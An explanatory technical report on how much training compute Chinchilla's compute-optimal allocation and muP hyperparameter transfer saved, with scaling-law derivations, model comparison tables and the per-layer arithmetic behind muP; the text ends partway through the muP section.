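# How much compute did compute-optimal allocation and hyperparameter transfer save?

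## The question and how a compute-equivalent gain is calculated

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of a text. Before training one, a developer chooses the network's size, the amount of training text, and finer settings such as how strongly each batch of text changes the network. Two pieces of research changed how developers make these choices. The Chinchilla research, named after a model that DeepMind trained in 2022, showed that developers had been building models too large for the amount of text they used. The maximal update parametrization, or muP, dates from 2021 and 2022 and lets a developer tune the finer settings on a small model and reuse them on a large one.

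The question is how much extra compute compute-optimal allocation (Chinchilla) and hyperparameter transfer (muP) were each worth to the developers of the largest models. Published figures for Chinchilla range from about 1.25 times to about 4 times. The top of that range comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), who calculated a factor of 1.75 for models the size of OpenAI's GPT-2 and 4 for models the size of Google's PaLM in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) calculated a factor of 3.7 for a training budget typical of 2023 in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. The usual figure for muP measures the compute used for tuning. In *Tensor Programs V*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022) found hyperparameters for a model of 6.7 billion parameters using 7% of the compute needed to train it once. Comparing that figure with a factor of 4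 requires further assumptions.

### Parameters, tokens and loss

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the network, and N stands for how many there are. Tokens are the words and fragments of words into which software cuts the training text; D is the number the model reads during training. Developers count compute in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each a single addition or multiplication. For every token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition while the network makes its prediction. Working out how to correct the parameter afterwards costs about twice as much again. Two plus four makes six, so total training compute is roughly

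$$C = 6ND.$$

Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which took about $5.9 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP. Allocation is how a developer divides a fixed compute budget between parameters and tokens, so doubling the parameters means halving the tokens.

The usual measure of the result is cross-entropy loss. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the token that actually came next, averaged over a large body of text. A lower loss is better. A loss of 1.9 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among $e^{1.9}$, or about 6.7, equally likely tokens.

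Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, the Chinchilla paper, trained over 400 models of various sizes on various amounts of text and fitted a formula to their final losses:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

E is the loss that would remain for a perfect predictor, because text is never fully predictable. The second term is the penalty for having a finite number of parameters, and the third is the penalty for training on a finite amount of text. A and B set the size of the two penalties, and the exponents $\alpha$ and $\beta$ determine how fast they shrink as the model or the dataset grows. The fitted values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, $\alpha$ = 0.34 and $\beta$ = 0.28. With these values, a model with 280 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens, as Gopher (Chinchilla's predecessor at DeepMind)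 was, has a parameter penalty of about 0.05 and a data penalty of about 0.25, so more text would have helped it far more than more parameters. The sum of the two penalties is the reducible loss, and everything that follows depends on this rather than on the total loss.

The formula has no term for hyperparameters, the values that the developer picks and that training does not learn. Using it assumes that the developer chose them well. One example is the learning rate, which governs the size of each correction during training. The only sure way to find the best learning rate for a model is to train the model at several rates and compare the results. This is routine for small models, and Gundlach and colleagues tried eight rates at each of eleven widths, using short runs. Eight full-length trials at Gopher's reported $5.76 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP would take $4.6 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP to produce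 one well-tuned model. Hoffmann and colleagues note that it is typically feasible to train a model of this size only once.

### The compute-equivalent gain

The term "compute-equivalent gain" comes from Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They wanted to compare techniques that improve a model after its main training, such as teaching it to use a web browser. Results for different techniques were in different units, such as points on a mathematics test or accuracy on trivia questions, so they converted each improvement into training compute. The method takes two models trained with the same compute C, one with the enhancement and one without, and estimates the compute C' that the plain model would have needed to match the enhanced one. The gain is C'/C. Both models should have the best allocation for their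 budget, since otherwise part of the measured gain comes from the baseline's poor allocation.

Researchers now use this calculation for every kind of change to a training method, not only for techniques applied after training. Gundlach and colleagues define the compute-equivalent gain as a function f, where the new method needs compute C/f(C) to match the old method's result with compute C. A published figure such as "3.7 times" is the value of f at one chosen C.

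When f is the same at every scale, the distinction hardly matters, and on a chart of loss against compute the new method's curve is the old one shifted sideways. *Nested Sparsity for Scalable Pretraining and Continual Learning*, a 2026 paper on a new network architecture, gives an example in which two architectures share the same exponents. The gain is then constant at every loss, even as the difference between their losses shrinks toward zero. A small gap in loss between two very large models can therefore correspond to a large difference in compute.

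Chinchilla's gain does change with scale, so "the gain at $10^{24}$ FLOP" has two correct values, depending on whether $10^{24}$ is the new method's budget or the old method's. Suppose the old method needs $4 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP to match the new method at $10^{24}$. Counting from the new method's budget, the gain is 4. If the new method needs $4 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP to match the old method at $10^{24}$, the gain counted from the old method's budget is 2.5. Davidson and colleagues point out this ambiguity. Their recipe starts from the new method's budget, whereas the Chinchilla estimates of Ho and colleagues and of Gundlach and colleagues start from the old method's.

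Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, defines effective compute as the physical training compute multiplied by the gain of the methods in use. If a method is twice as efficient as its predecessor, spending $10^{24}$ FLOP with it amounts to $2 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP of effective compute. Multiplying the gains of several methods can give the wrong total. Gundlach and colleagues measured a set of improvements one at a time, and the product of the separate gains was 21.7, but the gain was 7.9 when they tested the whole set at once. So even if Chinchilla and muP each had an agreed gain, multiplying the two may not give the gain from using both.

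### From a difference in loss to a difference in compute

Most estimates start with a loss that is somewhat too high and use the Chinchilla formula to convert the excess into an equivalent amount of wasted compute.

Replace D by C/(6N) and look for the N that makes the loss smallest. At the best point, moving a little compute from text to parameters neither helps nor hurts, which requires

$$\frac{\alpha A}{N^{\alpha}} = \frac{\beta B}{D^{\beta}}.$$

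The two penalties thus stay in a fixed proportion to one another, whatever the budget. Together with C = 6ND this makes the best N grow as $C^{\beta/(\alpha+\beta)}$ and the best D as $C^{\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)}$. Put those back into the formula and both penalties turn out to shrink at the same rate, so that on the best allocation

$$L - E = K\,C^{-g}, \qquad g = \frac{\alpha\beta}{\alpha+\beta},$$

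with K a constant. Now take a run whose reducible loss is r times what the best allocation would have given for the same C. The best allocation could have reached that poorer result with a smaller budget C', where $K\,C'^{-g} = r\,K\,C^{-g}$. Hence

$$\frac{C}{C'} = r^{1/g}.$$

The fitted exponents give g = 0.154, so 1/g is about 6.5. That is a steep power.

Suppose a developer spends $1.9 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP. Under the fitted formula, the best allocation would reach a loss of 1.89, of which 0.20 is reducible. The developer divides the budget badly and reaches 1.91, of which 0.22 is reducible. The total loss is only 1% too high, but the reducible loss is 10% too high, so the developer used about $1.1^{6.5} \approx 1.86$ times as much compute as necessary. The best allocation would have reached 1.91 with $1.0 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, so nearly half the compute was wasted.

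The same steepness makes these estimates sensitive to the fitted values of E and the exponent, and much of the disagreement about Chinchilla comes from differences in such values. Nobody observes E directly, and the fits that Gundlach and colleagues collect from several datasets range from 1.68 to 2.01. If E in the example were 1.79 and the exponent stayed the same, the reducible losses would be 0.10 and 0.12, and the gain would rise from 1.9 to 3.3 with no change in any measured loss. In their own small-scale experiments, on different data and with a different tokenizer, Gundlach and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.093 instead of 0.154. At that value, removing a 10% excess in reducible loss takes 2.8 times as much compute.

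Developers make the same calculation in their daily work, mostly under other names. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a team that fits a curve of loss against compute to a series of baseline models of increasing size. The team uses the curve to estimate how much compute the baseline would need to match each proposed change, and calls the ratio "compute efficiency". It adopts a change only if the ratio improves reliably across sizes and the change does not harm stability or results on later tests. *LeRoPE* (2026), a paper on how models keep track of word order, reports a "compute multiplier" of 1.034 at its largest scale, meaning that the standard technique needs 3.4% more compute to match it. The paper's trained models are far apart in compute, so it interpolates between them, and it warns that linear interpolation across such gaps overstates the gain. Dario Amodei, the head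 of Anthropic, has said that companies regularly find small multipliers of about 1.2, sometimes ones of about 2, and occasionally ones of about 10 (quoted in Josephson, 2025, *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*).

### Three ways to save compute

A better training method can produce a better model with the same compute. Hoffmann and colleagues showed this with Chinchilla, which outperformed Gopher on the same compute budget by using a quarter of the parameters and over four times the text. The compute-equivalent gain measures the saving as how many times more compute the old method would need to match the new method's performance.

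It can also reduce the compute needed to find good settings, and the 7% figure from Yang and colleagues concerns the compute used by this search. The saving depends on what the developer would have done otherwise. It is enormous compared with a full-size search of eight runs, but Yang and colleagues say that such a search is not feasible for models of this size. The realistic alternative is to guess the settings from experience with smaller models, which takes almost no compute but may leave the final model worse than it could have been. The benefit of searching then shows up in the final model's loss. If guessed settings left the reducible loss 5% too high, to take an invented figure, better settings would be equivalent to multiplying training compute by $1.05^{6.5}$, or about 1.37. After accounting for the 7% used by the search, the net gain would be a factor of 1.28. A real figure has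 to come from experiments that compare muP with the guesses and rules developers would otherwise have used.

Failed runs also use compute. Yang and colleagues list training instability among the effects of badly chosen hyperparameters, and a developer who loses a run halfway and starts again uses the compute of one and a half runs. A curve fitted to the final losses of finished runs leaves out the compute lost this way. Gundlach and colleagues similarly report that some of the changes they tested barely improved efficiency in FLOP but made training noticeably more dependable. An estimate that mixes these savings can easily count the same benefit twice, once as an avoided search and again as a better model.

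### Who uses the estimates

Forecasters use compute-equivalent gains the most. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), which models how fast AI might improve once it does its own research, pools four estimates of progress in efficiency. In one of them, Ho and colleagues found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every 8.4 months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, the compute-equivalent gain of 2 to 4 from Chinchilla equals 8 to 16 months of progress, according to Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models*.

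People who write rules based on training compute also need these numbers. A threshold in FLOP covers fewer of the capable models as methods improve, and Josephson argues that gains available even at small scale make such thresholds harder to set. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, use compute-equivalent gains to argue that restrictions on chips can slow progress but not stop it entirely.

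The estimates also come up in a dispute over whether published research on training, some of it motivated by safety, sped up AI capabilities. The wide range of estimates for Chinchilla matters a great deal in this dispute. Gundlach and colleagues put the growth in training compute for notable models at about 4.1 times a year. At that pace, a developer without Chinchilla could have made up for a 1.25-fold gain by waiting about two months for a larger compute budget, and for a 4-fold gain by waiting almost a year.

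## 2020 to 2022: From Kaplan's allocation rule to Chinchilla's

OpenAI researchers published the first widely used rule for dividing a training budget in January 2020. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion on datasets of 22 million to 23 billion tokens, taken from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. The parameter counts exclude embedding parameters, which turn each token into a list of numbers, because the trends looked cleaner without them. A standard run made 250,000 updates to the network with about half a million tokens in each, for a total of 131 billion tokens, or nearly six passes through the full dataset.

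Kaplan and colleagues found that loss falls as a power law. With plenty of text and training time, a model with $N$ parameters had a loss of about $(8.8 \times 10^{13}/N)^{0.076}$, so doubling the parameters lowers the loss by about 5%. A similar law held for the amount of text, with an exponent of 0.095. Neither law has a constant like the $E$ in the Chinchilla formula, although they say the trends must level off eventually.

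The advice on allocation comes from a third formula, which describes how loss falls during a run:

$$L(N,S) = \left(\frac{6.5 \times 10^{13}}{N}\right)^{0.077} + \left(\frac{2.1 \times 10^{3}}{S}\right)^{0.76}$$

S is the number of updates the run would have needed with very large batches (a batch is the text the model reads between updates). The first term is the loss that a model of size N approaches if training goes on indefinitely. The second is the extra loss from stopping after S updates. Doubling the number of updates cuts this second term by about 40%, so it soon becomes small, and from then on a bigger model is a better use of compute than a longer run. According to the formula, the best point to stop is when the loss is still about 10% above the level the model would eventually reach.

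Kaplan and colleagues estimated that researchers typically trained a model until its loss was only 2% above the lowest loss it could reach. To reach the same loss, their own recipe used 2.7 times as many parameters, 7.7 times fewer updates and 65% less compute. That is a compute-equivalent gain of about 2.9, so the rule that Chinchilla replaced was also supposed to save compute. Hoffmann and colleagues later agreed that training of large models should stop well above their lowest possible loss, but disagreed about how far above.

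### The rule in FLOP

Kaplan's rule is that the best number of parameters grows as compute to the power 0.73, which leaves an exponent of 0.27 for tokens. Gundlach and colleagues convert it from the original units into FLOP:

$$N = 3.6 \times 10^{-6}\, C^{0.73}, \qquad D = 4.6 \times 10^{4}\, C^{0.27}$$

Ten times as much compute therefore calls for a model 5.4 times as large but only 1.9 times as many training tokens. The number of tokens per parameter falls as compute budgets grow, from 2.8 at $10^{21}$ FLOP to about 0.12 at $10^{24}$ FLOP.

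In Kaplan's rule, C is the minimum compute needed to reach a given loss, which a developer only achieves with small batches. Larger batches let more chips work at once but use more compute in total. Kaplan and colleagues consider what they call the critical batch size a reasonable compromise, and a run at that size uses twice the minimum compute. A developer who trains that way should therefore use half the budget as C in the formula for N. The recommended model is then 40% smaller and is trained on about 66% more text. Hoffmann and colleagues seem to have read the rule this way. They put Kaplan's best model for $10^{21}$ FLOP at 4.68 billion parameters, which matches the halved budget exactly, whereas the conversion by Gundlach and colleagues gives 7.7 billion. The choice affects any estimate that uses the rule as its baseline.

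Kaplan and colleagues also saw that the rule could not hold forever. It adds text so slowly that, at some compute budget, the loss predicted from compute falls below the lowest loss that much text allows. They estimated that this would happen at about $10^4$ petaflop-days, or $8.6 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, with about a trillion parameters and a trillion tokens, and warned that the figures could be off by a factor of ten either way. The scaling laws had to break down at or before that point, which Kaplan and colleagues described as many orders of magnitude away. Within a few months, however, OpenAI had trained a model with more than a third of that compute.

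### What developers actually trained

That model was GPT-3, and it did not follow the rule, even though all ten people who wrote the scaling-laws paper also co-wrote the GPT-3 paper. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) describes a model with 175 billion parameters, trained on 300 billion tokens. At the same compute, the rule as converted above gives about 510 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, so GPT-3 had about a third of the recommended parameters and was trained on about three times the recommended number of tokens.

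The table shows the same comparison for Gopher, PaLM and Megatron-Turing NLG, a model from Microsoft and Nvidia. PaLM had 540 billion parameters, and Ho and colleagues report 1.44 training tokens per parameter, or about 780 billion tokens. Compute throughout is 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens.

| Model | Compute (FLOP) | Actual parameters / tokens | Tokens per parameter | Kaplan's rule, full budget | Kaplan's rule, halved budget |
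|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | $3.2 \times 10^{23}$ | 175 billion / 300 billion | 1.7 | 510 billion / 100 billion | 310 billion / 170 billion |
| Gopher | $5.0 \times 10^{23}$ | 280 billion / 300 billion | 1.1 | 720 billion / 120 billion | 440 billion / 190 billion |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | $8.6 \times 10^{23}$ | 530 billion / 270 billion | 0.5 | 1.1 trillion / 130 billion | 640 billion / 220 billion |
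| PaLM | $2.5 \times 10^{24}$ | 540 billion / 780 billion | 1.4 | 2.3 trillion / 180 billion | 1.4 trillion / 300 billion |

(With DeepMind's own, higher count of Gopher's compute, the full-budget figure rises to about 800 billion parameters.)

On either reading, all four models had fewer parameters and more training text than they would have had under the rule. PaLM was the furthest from the rule, at between a quarter and two fifths of the recommended size. Megatron-Turing NLG was the closest, at about four fifths on the halved budget.

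Developers who departed from the rule did not necessarily reject it. Kaplan and colleagues had remarked that researchers usually train smaller models for longer than is most efficient, because of hardware constraints. They had also calculated that a model between 0.6 and 2.2 times the best size needs only 20% more compute. On the halved budget, GPT-3 was 0.57 times the best size, just outside that range. So a team could believe the rule and still pick a smaller model that was easier to train and cheaper to run. Others departed from it knowingly. *What Language Model to Train if You Have One Million GPU Hours?* (2022) notes that its test models, which had 1.3 billion parameters and were trained on 112 billion tokens, were well past the point that Kaplan and colleagues considered optimal.

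The rule's influence is easier to see in how models grew. Between GPT-3 and Megatron-Turing NLG, parameters tripled while training tokens fell slightly. This favored parameters even more than the rule did, since it would have increased tokens by about 30%. Hoffmann and colleagues observe that most large models of the period were trained on about 300 billion tokens, which they connect with both Kaplan's advice and GPT-3's example.

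The saving from Chinchilla therefore depends on whether we compare it with Kaplan's rule or with what developers did. Chinchilla's rule calls for about 20 tokens per parameter. The actual models had between 0.5 and 1.7, while Kaplan's rule gives between 0.08 and 0.55 for the same budgets. Kaplan's rule is further from the new optimum, so the saving over the rule is larger than the saving over practice. Gundlach and colleagues calculate the saving over the rule, and they acknowledge that it is unclear which recipe many developers were using. For GPT-3's budget, Kaplan's rule gives a model of 510 billion parameters, but nobody with that budget trained one, so Chinchilla did not save the compute it would have wasted.

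Developers' actual practice is the better baseline for measuring how much Chinchilla helped them, but it is also imperfect, because it is unclear what they would have done without the paper. They might have kept adding parameters while training on a constant 300 billion tokens, as the sequence from GPT-3 to Megatron-Turing NLG suggests, or gradually moved to training on more text, as Google did with PaLM.

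### Were GPT-3 and PaLM close to Kaplan's recommendation?

Ho and colleagues conclude that developers roughly followed Kaplan's rule, because GPT-3 was trained on 1.7 tokens per parameter and PaLM on 1.44, which they call close to Kaplan's recommendation. This is hard to reconcile with the table, where the rule gives at most 0.55 tokens per parameter for GPT-3 and at most 0.21 for PaLM.

The likely explanation is that the scaling-laws paper contains more than one formula from which a reader can work out an optimum. Ho and colleagues say that they defined a loss function L(N, D) for Kaplan's laws and minimised it at each compute budget. The paper has a formula of just that form:

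$$L(N,D) = \left[\left(\frac{N_c}{N}\right)^{\alpha_N/\alpha_D} + \frac{D_c}{D}\right]^{\alpha_D}$$

The values fitted to it are $\alpha_N = 0.076$, $\alpha_D = 0.103$, $N_c = 6.4 \times 10^{13}$ and $D_c = 1.8 \times 10^{13}$. Replace D by C/(6N), as in the Chinchilla calculation, and look for the lowest loss at GPT-3's compute. The answer is 171 billion parameters and 308 billion tokens, almost exactly what OpenAI trained. At PaLM's compute it is 566 billion parameters and 745 billion tokens, which is again very close. (The paper also lists slightly different values, from separate fits, and these give 137 billion parameters and 383 billion tokens for GPT-3.)

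If this is the calculation behind the remark, the arithmetic is right but the formula is the wrong one. Kaplan and colleagues fitted it to models trained repeatedly on a limited dataset until their loss on unseen text stopped improving. D in that formula is the amount of distinct text, not the number of tokens processed, so 6ND is not the compute those runs used. They use the formula to derive how much data is needed to avoid overfitting, and they say that this amount does not typically correspond to the most efficient use of compute. The exponent of 0.73, which Hoffmann and colleagues and Gundlach and colleagues both treat as Kaplan's recommendation, comes from Kaplan and colleagues' separate analysis of compute-efficient training. The close match with GPT-3 may be a coincidence.

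### How Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the best allocation

In March 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind estimated the best allocation again, in three ways, using about 400 models. Most of these had over 500 million parameters, while many of Kaplan's had fewer than 100 million. They also matched the schedule for lowering the learning rate to the length of each run. Kaplan's team had used one schedule for all models, and Hoffmann and colleagues attribute part of Kaplan's error to this difference.

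**Fixed sizes.** They trained models of different sizes, from 70 million to over 10 billion parameters, four times each, with the longest run 16 times the length of the shortest. Each run gives a curve of loss against compute used so far. They smoothed and overlaid these curves, then found the run with the lowest loss at each of 1,500 compute values and noted its model size and how many tokens it had been trained on by then. In power laws fitted to these points, the best model size and number of tokens both grow as compute to the power 0.50. For Gopher's compute budget, this method gives 67 billion parameters and 1.5 trillion tokens.

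**Equal-compute curves.** Hoffmann and colleagues fixed nine budgets, from $6 \times 10^{18}$ to $3 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP, and trained models of different sizes at each, up to 16 billion parameters. At a fixed budget, a model's size determines its number of training tokens. Plotting final loss against model size for each budget gives a valley, with models that are too small on the left and models trained on too few tokens on the right. They found the lowest point of each valley by fitting a parabola, then fitted a power law through the nine points. The exponents were 0.49 for parameters and 0.51 for tokens. This is the most direct of the methods, because it compares only finished runs and assumes nothing about the shape of the loss formula. Repeating it on web text and computer code gave parameter exponents of 0.50 and 0.53, respectively.

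**A fitted formula.** They also fitted the formula from the previous section to the final losses from both sets of experiments. They chose the values of E, A, B, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ that brought predicted and observed losses closest together, giving large misses less weight than ordinary least squares would so that a few odd runs could not dominate. Minimizing the predicted loss for a fixed compute budget then gave exponents of 0.46 for parameters and 0.54 for tokens, and a best size of 40 billion parameters for Gopher's budget. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, found errors in this method's coefficients.

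All of these exponents are far from Kaplan's 0.73 and 0.27. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that parameters and tokens should grow at about equal rates, so a run with four times the compute should use about twice the parameters and twice the tokens.

The usual figure of 20 tokens per parameter is consistent with two of the methods but not with the fitted formula. The fixed-size method gives an optimum of about 20 tokens per parameter for a model with a billion parameters and 21 for one with a trillion. Equal-compute curves give 20 and 26. The fitted formula gives 27 and 94, so the methods nearly agree for the smaller model but differ by a factor of more than four for the larger. This is a problem for estimates of Chinchilla's gain, because most of them need a formula for the loss and so rely on the fitted one.

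By any of these methods, the models of the day were much too large for their compute budgets. The fixed-size estimates put the optimal compute for a model of GPT-3's size at about 12 times what GPT-3 used, and for one of Gopher's size at 17 times what Gopher used. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) likewise puts both at 1 to 2 tokens per parameter, against a target of 20.

The estimates also have a weakness at large scale. When Hoffmann and colleagues fitted separate lines to the small, middle and large budgets in their data, the slopes differed, and the trend suggested that the best models at the largest budgets might be even smaller than estimated. They left this curvature out of the main analysis. Gopher's budget was about 190 times the largest in the equal-compute experiments, so any claim about models of that size was an extrapolation, which made a full-scale test worthwhile.

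### Chinchilla against Gopher

The predicted compute-optimal model size for Gopher's budget ranged from 40 to about 70 billion parameters. DeepMind trained Chinchilla at the top of that range, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, partly because a smaller model would have needed even more text. Chinchilla's compute budget was about equal to Gopher's, though it comes out 17% larger when both are calculated as 6ND.

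Chinchilla predicted text better on all 19 parts of the Pile, a large collection of different kinds of writing. The results are in bits per byte, which is loss per unit of raw text and can be compared between models with different tokenizers. Bits per byte fell from 0.691 to 0.667 on general web pages, from 0.377 to 0.337 on computer code, and from 0.656 to 0.548 on old books. The table gives results on other tests. Its first row shows perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better. The other rows show the percentage of correct answers.

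| Test | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| WikiText-103 (Wikipedia articles, perplexity) | 7.75 | 7.16 |
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 60.0 | 67.6 |
| BIG-bench (62 varied tasks) | 54.4 | 65.1 |
| RACE-h (harder reading comprehension) | 71.6 | 82.3 |
| LAMBADA (predicting a passage's last word) | 74.5 | 77.4 |
| Natural Questions (factual recall, five examples given) | 24.5 | 31.5 |
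| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions, no examples given) | 29.5 | 43.6 |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 79.2 | 80.8 |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 81.8 | 81.8 |

Chinchilla did better than Gopher on 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects and worse on four, including college mathematics and formal logic. On some common-sense tests its scores were barely higher. Hoffmann and colleagues gave less weight to the text-prediction results than to the exams and question answering, because Chinchilla was trained on over four times as much text, which made it more likely that some of the test passages were in its training data.

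The fitted formula predicts only a small difference in loss, about 0.06 (1.99 for Gopher and 1.94 for Chinchilla), but Chinchilla scored 7.6 percentage points higher on MMLU.

The result is good evidence that Gopher was too large for its budget. Hoffmann and colleagues had made the prediction from much smaller runs, and it held at a scale where it could easily have failed. But the test does not show where the best allocation lies. DeepMind did not train a model with 40 billion or 120 billion parameters at this budget, so 10 or 40 tokens per parameter might have done as well as 20. The test also does not give a compute-equivalent gain.

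The two models also differed in more than size and text:

- DeepMind trained Chinchilla with AdamW, a variant of the Adam algorithm that it had used for Gopher. Both algorithms turn the measured errors into updates of the parameters. In side-by-side runs with 417 million and 1.4 billion parameters, AdamW ended with the better model, although it only pulled ahead about 80% of the way through.
- For Chinchilla, the software kept a more precise copy of the parameters during training. In a test with 680 million parameters, this and AdamW together clearly beat Gopher's setup.
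- The tokenizer changed slightly. About 94% of its tokens were the same as Gopher's, and the new version handled mathematics and chemistry better.
- The mix of text shifted a little, for example from 27% to 30% books and from 3% to 4% code.
- Chinchilla's peak learning rate was 2.5 times Gopher's, and its batches were half as large. Both models had 80 layers, but Chinchilla's were half as wide, and the best learning rate usually changes with width.

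The changes to the optimizer and the numerical precision both helped Chinchilla, so allocation does not account for the whole improvement. How much came from the other changes is unknown at this scale. Hoffmann and colleagues call them minor, but tested them only on models at least 50 times smaller than Chinchilla. To separate the effects, DeepMind would have had to retrain Gopher at full size with the new setup. Either model might also have improved with better tuning, because the team relied on earlier work and rules of thumb for settings other than size and training length, such as learning rates.

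A smaller experiment in the same paper comes closer to isolating the effect of allocation. At $10^{21}$ FLOP, Hoffmann and colleagues trained one model with 2.80 billion parameters, close to their own recommendation, and one with 4.74 billion, close to Kaplan's on the halved budget. Both had the same batch size, peak learning rate and ratio of depth to width. The smaller model read about 60 billion tokens, compared with 35 billion for the larger one, and finished with the lower loss. This confirms that Kaplan's rule made models too large. But the two sizes differ by a factor of only 1.7, and the gap between the rules widens at larger budgets, so the experiment doesn't show how much this hurt a model like GPT-3.

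Chinchilla can also be compared with Megatron-Turing NLG, which used nearly 1.5 times as much compute. Hoffmann and colleagues report results for both models under comparable conditions on five tests. Chinchilla scored higher on four of them, with 83.7% against 78.2% on a set of yes-or-no questions and narrow leads on the other three, and was 0.2 points behind on PIQA. Taken at face value, these results suggest that Chinchilla's recipe was more than 1.5 times as compute-efficient as Megatron-Turing NLG's. However, different companies trained the two models on different text, so the figure is only rough.

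Chinchilla's smaller size also saves compute when the model is run or fine-tuned, which a compute-equivalent gain for training leaves out. The compute needed to process a token is roughly proportional to the number of parameters, so Chinchilla takes about a quarter as much compute to run as Gopher, and fine-tuning it on the same amount of new text reduces compute by a similar factor. For a developer with many users, this saving may matter more than the one in training compute. It also gives developers a reason to train on more than 20 tokens per parameter, using models that are smaller than Chinchilla's rule recommends but need less compute to run.

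## 2021 to 2022: Reusing a small model's settings on a large one

A developer can use Chinchilla's rule to choose a model's size and the amount of training text, but not its learning rate. Testing different rates at full size takes too much compute. Under the standard parametrization, the best rate for a small model can't be reused on a larger one, because it changes with the network's width, which is the number of values each layer passes on for each token.

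In *Tensor Programs V*, Yang, Hu and colleagues demonstrated the problem on small image classifiers with widths from 256 to 8,192. The best learning rate shifted by about a factor of ten, and the best rate for the narrowest network gave very bad results on the widest. Transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, had the same problem. Developers already knew something of this from experience. OpenAI, for instance, had lowered the learning rate as its GPT-3 models grew.

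### What happens inside one layer

Take a hidden layer, one that lies between the network's first and last layers, with $n$ inputs and $n$ outputs. Each output is a weighted sum of the inputs:

$$y_i = \sum_{j=1}^{n} W_{ij}\,x_j$$

Suppose each input $x_j$ has a size of about 1. The standard parametrization initializes the weights randomly with variance $1/n$, so a typical weight has a size of about $1/\sqrt{n}$. Because the $n$ terms in the sum have random signs, they largely cancel, and the sum is only about $\sqrt{n}$ times the size of a typical term. The output therefore has a size of about $\sqrt{n} \times 1/\sqrt{n} = 1$, whatever the width.

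Training upsets this balance. The gradient of a weight measures how much the loss changes when the weight changes. Adam, the usual algorithm for updating language models, divides each gradient by its own recent typical size, so every weight moves by about the learning rate $\eta$, whether its gradient is large or small. On the first step it moves by exactly $\eta$, up or down. For a single training example, the gradient of $W_{ij}$ is $\delta_i x_j$, where $\delta_i$ measures how the loss depends on output $i$. The weight therefore changes by $-\eta\,\text{sign}(\delta_i)\,\text{sign}(x_j)$. If the same input comes round again, the output has changed by

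$$\Delta y_i = -\eta\,\text{sign}(\delta_i)\sum_{j=1}^{n}|x_j|$$

Each weight moved in a direction that matches the sign of its input, so the terms no longer cancel and the sum grows as $n$ instead of $\sqrt{n}$. A different input would match the old one only partly, but the sum would still be proportional to $n$.

With a learning rate of 0.001 and inputs that average 1 in size, one update changes each output by about 0.26 at width 256 and by about 4.1 at width 4,096. The outputs start at a size of about 1, so the change is moderate for the narrow layer and far too large for the wide one. Dividing the wide layer's learning rate by 16, the ratio of the widths, reduces its change to about 0.26. A learning rate proportional to $1/n$ keeps the effect of an update the same at every width $n$.

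The same reasoning may explain why Google could train its T5 models, from 220 million to 11 billion parameters, with one set of hyperparameters. Google used Adafactor, an algorithm that scales each update to the size of the weights it changes. Yang and colleagues calculate that a typical entry of such an update shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the model's width. The update's effect on the output therefore grows only as $\sqrt{n}$. Between widths 256 and 4,096, it grows fourfold, while the effect of an Adam update grows sixteenfold.

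Lowering the learning rate of the whole network is only a partial solution, because the input layer doesn't need a lower rate. The input layer of a language model stores a list of $n$ numbers, called an embedding, for each token and looks it up when the token occurs. The lookup doesn't sum over the width, so an update changes each number by about $\eta$ whatever the width. The hidden layers become unstable if the learning rates are left alone, but if a developer divides every rate by $n$, the embeddings of a very wide model hardly learn. Yang and colleagues measured Transformers over the first four Adam updates and found that the changes in the output scores grew with width, while the changes in the embeddings did not.

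Under the standard parametrization, even the best single learning rate is thus a compromise between layers. This affects the compute estimate because muP could improve the final model as well as reduce the compute needed for the search. In a test at width 8,192, a Transformer in muP reached a lower training loss than a standard one with its best learning rate. However, the test used a small collection of Wikipedia text, so it is weak evidence of how large the benefit would be in a large language model.

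### The muP rules

Yang and Hu (2020) proposed muP in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks* for plain gradient descent, which does not rescale gradients as Adam does. The method is called "maximal update" because it updates every layer as much as possible without making the network's internal values grow with width. *Tensor Programs V* extended the rules to Adam.

The table shows how each quantity should change with the width $n$. The developer tunes the constants in front of these factors as hyperparameters. In the last row, $d$ is the length of the two lists of numbers that a Transformer multiplies together to decide how much attention one token gives another.

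| Part of the network | Initial variance | Adam learning rate | Multiplier on the result | Standard parametrization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input weights and all biases | constant | constant | 1 | the same |
| Hidden weights | $1/n$ | $1/n$ | 1 | constant learning rate |
| Output weights | constant | constant | $1/n$ | initial variance $1/n$, multiplier 1 |
| Attention scores | not applicable | not applicable | $1/d$ | multiplier $1/\sqrt{d}$ |

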